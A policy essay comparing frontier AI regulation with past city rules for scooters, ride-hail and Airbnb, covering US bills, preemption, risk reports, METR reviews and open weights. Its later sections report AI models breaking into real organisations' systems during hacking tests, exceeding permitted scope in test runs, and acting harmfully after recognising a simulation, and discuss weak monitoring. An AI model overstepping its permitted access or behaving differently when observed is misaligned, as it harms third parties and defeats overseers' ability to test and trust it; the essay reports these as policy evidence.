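Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it is the only one of the three that resembles a scooter permit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It probably developed from the plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not take effect until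 the middle of 2028.

Past AI bills give little reason to expect Congress to act quickly. Eleven cleared committee over the summer of 2026, including one that would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on advanced AI developers. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Risk reports and city data feeds

Los Angeles received data on each scooter's movements in real time, in a format the city had written, and sent inspectors to check it. Governments learn about frontier models mainly from documents that the companies write. The most detailed is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The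 report also includes a long list of limitations and a review in which Claude, the company's own model, evaluates the assessment.

An inspector can check a scooter count by walking down the street, but claims about misalignment are much harder to check. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She worries that the current enthusiasm for "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. This is a fair objection to treating a signed-off risk report like an inspected vehicle.

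METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to check Anthropic's claims about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material that the public version left out. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

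Examples in the withheld material led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the public report would therefore have been more reassured than METR was. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since describing a gap in monitoring could help somebody exploit it. But the company decides which details to withhold, much as Cruise decided what California's motor vehicle officials would see of its crash.

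METR was also in a weaker position than a regulator because Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted its review, while no scooter company could veto Los Angeles's review of the city's scooter pilot. Anthropic used neither power, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Reviewers with better access may reach different conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much the models were speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows that an outsider with the data can reach a less comfortable conclusion than the company did, but the two reviews covered different risks, so they can't show how much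 of the difference between them came from access.

METR published the two reviews 97 and 113 days after July 15, whereas scooter companies in Los Angeles had only 24 hours to hand over a ride's route. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. An outside review as long as METR's would finish after that wait ended. Evaluators who already work inside the company could be much faster, and Anthropic has begun to let some in.

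A second weakness, shared with California's early ride-hail rules, is secrecy. Under SB 53, the incident reports and summaries of internal risk that companies send to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly account. San Francisco's planners got round the secrecy of Uber's trip reports by scraping data from the apps, but outsiders cannot collect an AI company's internal test results this way.

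Amodei conceded the basic problem in September when he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singled out. The cities' experience could provide part of the solution even while the science is young. Some facts about a model would already fit a fixed format, including its training compute, the date its developer began using it internally, and the time and severity of each incident. A regulator that had those facts for every company could at least see whether incidents were becoming more frequent, which it cannot learn from separately written essays.

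### Who would do the testing

Britain and the United States have well-known institutes that test frontier models before release, but neither institute can compel a company to submit a model. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute started with about $10 million from Congress in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept it in the Commerce Department.

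CAISI has no basis in statute. The Great American AI Act would have established it in law, had it license private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, and set a penalty of $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing would put trade secrets at risk. Uber made much the same complaint about its trip records.

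The choice between private auditors and government testers resembles the dispute over ride-hail drivers' background checks, where the state's own checks in Massachusetts rejected thousands of drivers whom the companies had passed. A private auditor paid by the companies has some reason to be lenient, and a CAISI licence would only partly offset that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a requirement to test before release would constrain labs only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

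A rough calculation suggests that the number of staff is manageable. Suppose each of five labs releases a model every two months, and each review takes ten people six weeks:

- 5 labs × 6 releases = 30 reviews a year
- 30 reviews × 60 person-weeks = 1,800 person-weeks
- 1,800 ÷ 45 working weeks = 40 full-time evaluators

The reviews could easily take twice as many people, and models that a company uses only internally would add to the work. But even 80 evaluators would be fewer than the British institute's technical staff. Hiring evaluators is harder than paying for the posts, because people who can test these models can earn far more at the labs. New York's rental office had an easier problem in 2023, since police cadets could help clear its backlog.

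### Federal override of state laws

Companies and their allies have asked Congress to override state AI laws, as state legislatures overrode city rules on ride-hail. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, although an executive order cannot itself override a state law.

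The attempts have since become narrower, though not steadily.

| Date | Proposal | What it would override |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Nearly all state AI laws, for ten years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | State laws on AI development, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New state laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosures |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws, in exchange for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
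| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | No stronger state law |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the June terms, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported the September terms. Bullock called the June draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would leave the country worse off than having no bill.

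The push for a federal override of state AI laws resembles the ride-hail case in some respects. Supporters make the same argument about a patchwork of rules, and companies again supply draft bills, as they did for many states' ride-hail laws. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. An override would also stop states from testing rules, as HB 100 stopped Austin. Ars Technica's *Trump loses more control over AI regulation as Illinois passes landmark law* (2026) describes a bill, passed by the Illinois legislature in May, that would require the largest developers to publish yearly results of third-party safety tests. Neither California nor New York requires that, so Illinois could show whether such tests find anything the companies missed, which would not have been possible under a broad federal override.

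But the states have defences that Austin lacked. They have senators, who voted almost unanimously to protect state law in 2025, and constitutional standing that cities don't. The companies are also less united than Uber and Lyft were. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts a federal override but says it should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The ride-hail laws usually removed duties that cities had already imposed, while the later federal AI bills would impose heavier duties than any state has. If Congress passed one of the December bills, states could still add their own requirements, as critics of ride-hail preemption had recommended.

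### What legislators said they had learned

Legislators working on AI have cited social media as a precedent more readily than Uber. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. This is direct evidence that a lawmaker tried to apply the lessons of one technology to another. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was openly calling for the government to license powerful models in the same period. That September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent licensing body.

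Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI in the three and a half years since, though in 2025 it passed a narrow law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Its record on social media was hardly better. In December 2025 the main bills on children's online safety were still stalled over enforcement and federal override of state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

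The same dispute over whether federal law should override state law then held up the AI bills. Blumenthal's lesson from social media was that Congress should act sooner. But Congress had also failed to agree on who should enforce a rule or whether states could go further, and acting sooner would not resolve that. In Peter May's terms, the senators had learned something about policy but very little about politics.

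A few people carried specific ideas from one technology to the next. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan wrote social media transparency bills, including the Social Media DATA Act, before she turned to AI. The FRONTIER Act also relies on disclosure and outside scrutiny. But the earlier bills never became law, so she had no results to learn from. One legislator's continuing interest is weaker evidence of learning than a tested rule like San Francisco's bicycle permit.

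California offers the best evidence of regulators learning. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. He then appointed an expert group, whose June 2025 report drew on the histories of tobacco, energy and the early internet to argue for transparency and outside checks. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". But AI companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047, and Newsom was unlikely to accept the duty he had vetoed a year earlier, whatever the experts wrote. The report probably influenced what the new law contained more than how strict it was.

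| Test | California and New York | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Late after ChatGPT, early for the most dangerous models in California | Slightly earlier than the states | A reporting order in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Data | Weak: companies write the reports, and incident reports are confidential | Better on paper: the Commission can demand documents and test models | By company consent |
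| Enforcement | Modest fines, and no power to stop a release | Large fines and a power of withdrawal, both only months old | None specific to frontier models |
| Revision | Good: both states rewrote their bills, and California must review its definitions every year | Too early to judge | Drafts change quickly, but there is no law to revise |
| Results | More disclosure, with no measure of safety | Too early to judge | A voluntary accord |

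In the accord of September 29, 2026, the leading labs promised at the White House to police themselves. The accord also endorsed evaluators working inside the companies. Four months earlier, President Trump had cancelled a plan for the government to vet frontier models, fearing it would hold back innovation. Voluntary agreements never settled where London's rental e-bikes could park, and the Paris codes of conduct for scooters were useful mainly until the law allowed stronger measures.

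### Regulatory capture, or a company asking for limits

Uber spent heavily to avoid rules like New York's cap, whereas several AI companies are asking to be regulated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to slow frontier development as a whole. He wants the government to be able to block training or releases, but opposes a general pause. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

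The generous reading is that each of these companies would accept a delay if its rivals had to accept one too, and only a law can make them all do so. Anthropic has also already postponed releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies that only wanted to look responsible would have had easier ways to do it.

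David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that smaller companies, which may adapt many models for different customers, cannot. This would be ordinary capture, like the New York hotel industry's campaign for Local Law 18.

Whether the charge holds depends largely on where a law sets its threshold. Anthropic's leaked draft bill covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Sacks warned that this would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He had a point, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that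 the Great American AI Act added a $50 million revenue floor to its basic definition of a frontier developer, while the state laws have no such floor in theirs. This answers much of the objection, since start-ups with little revenue would be exempt.

The charge fits the speed limit less well than it fits the audits. The limit would most constrain labs that use their own strongest models to build the next ones, including Anthropic. But if every lab must wait equally long, the leader keeps its advantage. A lab that is two months ahead of another is still two months ahead after both wait three months.

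Other critics think Anthropic asked for too little. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the leaked draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that competition for profit makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the plan is winning the race. Hashim and Sacks could both be right, because a bill can be lenient towards the largest firms and still burden small ones. The November plan is tougher than the October draft, so Anthropic's motives are best judged by which version its lobbyists support once Congress starts voting.

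Sacks's alternative is product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do but need no approval beforehand (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This would spare small companies the cost of audits. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want developers to be liable. But damages come only after the harm and are limited to what the company can pay. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability as a backstop that gives the other duties their force, and says nobody has yet turned the principle into a workable standard.

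Exempting small developers also has a drawback. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous, particularly ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

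## Differences between city vehicles and AI models

Evidence from cities can guide AI rules only if governments can learn about AI models in roughly the way cities learned about scooters. San Francisco learned quickly from its scooter pilot for four reasons. Residents could see the problem and complain about it. The problem occurred on sidewalks that the city managed. Officials could undo a mistake by impounding a scooter or letting a permit lapse. Staff also had plenty to compare, because people took nearly 250,000 rides in a few months while dozens of other cities ran their own trials.

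Cities learned more slowly when one of these four conditions was missing. Inspectors could not see which homes Airbnb hosts were renting out, and San Francisco had no authority over the robotaxis on its streets. Frontier models meet all four less well than scooters did, although a model that runs on its developer's servers comes closer to meeting them than one anybody can download.

### Impounding a scooter and recalling a model

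A developer can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. It can no longer do so once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because everyone who downloads them keeps a working copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in the model, it could publish a corrected version, but users would not have to install it.

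*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls such releases "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Z.AI has a commercial interest in defending open release, which makes its agreement on this point more convincing.

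The nearest city parallel to published model weights is New York's ban on selling unsafe e-bike batteries, which did not remove the batteries already in people's homes. Published weights would also remain in circulation after a ban, but unlike batteries they do not wear out and can be copied.

There are two reasons not to treat every open release as a likely disaster. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Open models also help defenders. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and the platform responded using a Chinese model on its own machines. A worldwide ban on strong open models would have removed that option.

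### Models from somewhere else

A city has authority only within its borders, but the scooters it regulates are used there too. People can use an AI model anywhere, regardless of which government has authority over its developer.

A government can set conditions for any company that sells its residents access to a hosted model, even if the company is based elsewhere, as the EU does with American developers. New York regulated Airbnb, a San Francisco company, in a similar way, by controlling when it could take a fee for a home in the city. But when people download a model's weights, there may be no sale to regulate and no company within the government's reach.

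Blocking a model's release in one country may also achieve little if developers elsewhere publish an equally strong one. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on the practical knowledge needed to misuse biology. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and leading Chinese open models did about as well. An American regulator that had blocked the release would have kept very little from a determined person.

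That reasoning supports leniency only for models that add little to what people can already download. It does not apply to the first open model to pass a dangerous threshold, and the government with authority over that model's developer may be the only one able to stop its release.

### Harm before release

In 2026 several models did harm while companies were still testing them. A scooter can't trip anyone until it is on the street, so cities never had to consider harm before launch. The timing test, which compares a rule's date with a launch date, would miss such harm.

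On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model it had not yet released. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been connected to the internet by mistake. One of the incidents involved an internal research model, which a rule that applied only from release might never have covered.

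Meta confirmed a similar case in August (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

San Francisco received almost 1,900 scooter complaints in less than a month, but nobody outside the AI companies was in a position to complain about their incidents. Anthropic reached two of its three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its cases in late July, decided that they did not require public disclosure, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had the story.

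Companies also use models internally for months before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to know what to ask for, but only regulation could make companies provide it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers might cut back on external releases to keep an advantage over competitors. If they do, rules that apply at release will cover a shrinking share of the risk.

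The same events prompted one of the quickest official responses in the comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that models had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 of its own test runs, in incidents between July 25 and 28. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the institute had changed its testing procedures by August 4. Changing internal procedures is much easier than passing a law, but this response shows that a public body with technical staff and direct access can learn within days.

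Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave such filters out. This casts doubt on the decision by Tse and colleagues to exclude loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction) from their framework. They excluded it because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

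### How quickly the evidence goes stale

Scooters barely changed during San Francisco's pilot, so what staff learned in the first month still applied in the last. An AI developer, however, may replace a model with a much more capable one before a regulator has finished studying it.

METR measures models' ability by the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If that continues, the growth over any period is

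growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Applied to the time regulators took in earlier waves, the formula gives these figures:

| Response | Time taken | Growth in task length over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's scooter law | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
| California's first ride-hail rules | 15 months | 18 times |
| California's robotaxi rules, counted from the Cruise crash | 31 months | About 390 times |
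| New York's second attempt to cap ride-hail | 36 months | About 1,000 times |

The last two rows extend the trend too far to be reliable. The second row is closer to what has already happened. The best models went from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, an average of one doubling every 4.2 months, though the later figure comes from a harder set of tasks. Most of one bill before Congress would take effect after 18 months, enough time for five doublings, or 32-fold growth.

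The exact rate is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which would mean an 11-fold increase over California's 15 months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. A 10 percent error would put the 18-fold figure between 14 and 25.

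A deeper problem is that task length may not measure what regulators care about. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The same proportional increase in task length can therefore represent different amounts of progress.

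Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more strongly. Using data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, benchmarks imply task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

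Naam is probably right that the table overstates how fast AI is changing ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But breaking into a network also has a checkable result, so the benchmark trend may be a fair guide to cyber risk even if it is a poor guide to uses such as political persuasion. Regulators have to plan for the dangerous uses that improve fastest.

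### Few governments and rare disasters

By 2021 researchers had counted 183 American cities with some kind of scooter policy. Only California, New York and the EU have passed laws aimed specifically at the risks posed by frontier developers, and New York's does not yet bind anyone. Even these few laws are hard to compare, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If a California rule makes a model safer, the model becomes safer in Texas too, which leaves no untreated group to measure the rule against.

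Disasters are also too rare to learn from directly. Los Angeles had 9.8 million scooter trips and 45 severe injuries in its pilot, enough to calculate a rate. Suppose that five AI developers each release six models a year and nothing terrible happens. If every release carried the same chance p of disaster, the chance of 30 safe releases in a row would be (1 − p)^30. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

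p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A year of about 30 safe releases could not rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, a risk of nearly 10 percent per release. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 safe releases, or a century at that pace. Later models will also be more capable than the ones in the sample, so a clean record is even weaker evidence that they are safe.

Near misses are more common, and aviation learns much from them, but AI's near misses do not yet form a usable record. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or one in about 23,500, whereas the British institute found that one run in 12 went beyond its scope. The rates differ so much mainly because the two counted different things in different kinds of test. City staff had a similar difficulty when each city asked scooter companies for data in its own format.

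OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) is an entry in an international incident monitor, which at least gives governments a shared list of incidents. The monitor relies on news coverage, so it could not have recorded Google's May incidents until September.

The incidents weren't independent, because the same testing firm, Irregular, had built or run the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. One faulty setup produced failures at several companies, which makes it hard to tell whose models or precautions were better. The shared setup also made the repair simpler, and Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems.

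### Where AI is easier to regulate

Some of the differences favour AI regulators. A hosted model is easier to correct than any vehicle because its developer can change it for every user at once or switch it off remotely. San Francisco had less control over scooters, which had to be physically collected. A regulator could also have a developer withdraw one dangerous function and leave the rest running, a narrow remedy like California's freeway order against Waymo.

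New models also arrive often. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that the newer model could complete tasks of about 12 hours, up from about five. At that pace, one developer would release nearly five top models a year, while San Francisco rewrites its scooter conditions every year or two. A regulator who misjudges one release can apply the lesson to the next within months.

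Anthropic's response to its incidents shows what a round of practice can produce. The company recreated the most worrying incident as a test. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. This is progress on the test, but the rate is still high.

But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the result. Its earlier pre-release audits had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Scooters behave the same whether or not an inspector is watching. The closest city case is Greyball, the Uber software that refused rides to officials, but Uber built it deliberately, whereas a model may behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it.

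Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so they should be easier to watch. A small team could know every one of them well, which no city could manage with thousands of Airbnb hosts. METR came close to knowing one company this well when it examined how much AI was speeding up research there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the group could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that would help rival developers.

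The reason is plausible, but Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more. A regulator with legal powers could avoid the dispute by seeing everything and publishing a summary, as New York's taxi regulator does when it keeps exact trip records but publishes only zones. Having few companies to regulate can also weaken a government's position. San Francisco lost much of its bargaining power over scooters when only two companies still wanted permits, and a government that depends on a few AI developers for its own work may find them hard to refuse.

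### Which tools carry over

Despite these differences, the tools that still work for AI models are mostly ones that apply before a release or that a regulator can use without first writing a new rule.

| Tool | Hosted models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Works, and can go backwards | Works until publication |
| Standing data duties | Work if they cover testing and internal use | Cover only the period before publication |
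| Pre-agreed triggers | Work if the measurements are sound | Need a wider safety margin |
| Expiry dates | Work, on a shorter cycle | Can end a permission but not recall a copy |
| Waiting for complaints | Misses harm that victims don't notice | Also comes too late |
| Fleet caps | Poor fit | No effect |

Staged access means letting a few users in first and widening the group as evidence comes in. California, for example, now requires robotaxi companies to test in steps of 50,000 miles. For AI, the stages could run from internal use to selected outside testers, then to general access through the developer's servers. Publication of the weights would come last because it is the only stage that cannot be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar tiered approach and would defer release of a model that cannot be released safely.

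Staged release would delay access for researchers who need the weights themselves and for users who can't send sensitive data to someone else's server. Hosting a model for months would also reveal little about what people could do with it after removing its safeguards, so testers would have to try that before publication.

Requirements to share data, like those behind Los Angeles's scooter feed, carry over well to AI, but they would have to start earlier. A useful record would include the date of each incident, the date someone noticed it, and who noticed it. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for seven months. A regulator that received these dates from every developer could see whether detection was getting faster, even if it could not judge the models themselves.

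Triggers agreed in advance are the best way for regulators to keep up with the pace of AI. California took 31 months after the Cruise crash to write new powers over robotaxis, but it took six days in November 2026 to use them against Waymo. The length of tasks AI models can complete would grow by about 4 percent in six days at METR's rate. For AI, legislators would settle in advance what happens when a model reaches a given capability or causes a given kind of incident. Anthropic did something similar on its own when it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble.

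Tse and colleagues propose "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. They argue that open models need more cautious triggers, because safeguards reduce some of the risk from a hosted model but may not survive once a model is published. The weak point is measurement, since a trigger tied only to test scores would not have fired before the 2026 incidents. Triggers should therefore also respond to events, such as a model entering a real system.

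Expiry dates force a review, but city permits last too long for AI. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow tenfold during a one-year permit and about a hundredfold during a two-year one. To review a model before task length had grown fourfold, a regulator would have to do so every seven months. San Francisco extended its scooter permits to 2028 partly because it was short of staff, so an AI rule also needs a consequence for missed reviews. Moving the model back one stage would be fairer than ending all access, which would punish a company for the regulator's delay, as New York did to law-abiding Airbnb hosts in 2023.

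Waiting for complaints was defensible for Paris's scooters because the early harm was mostly clutter that everyone could see. It is a poor approach to AI harms that victims learn about from the company responsible. Fleet caps suit AI even less. Cities limited scooters because each one takes up sidewalk space, but a single copy of a model can do serious damage, and regulators cannot count the copies once the weights are published.
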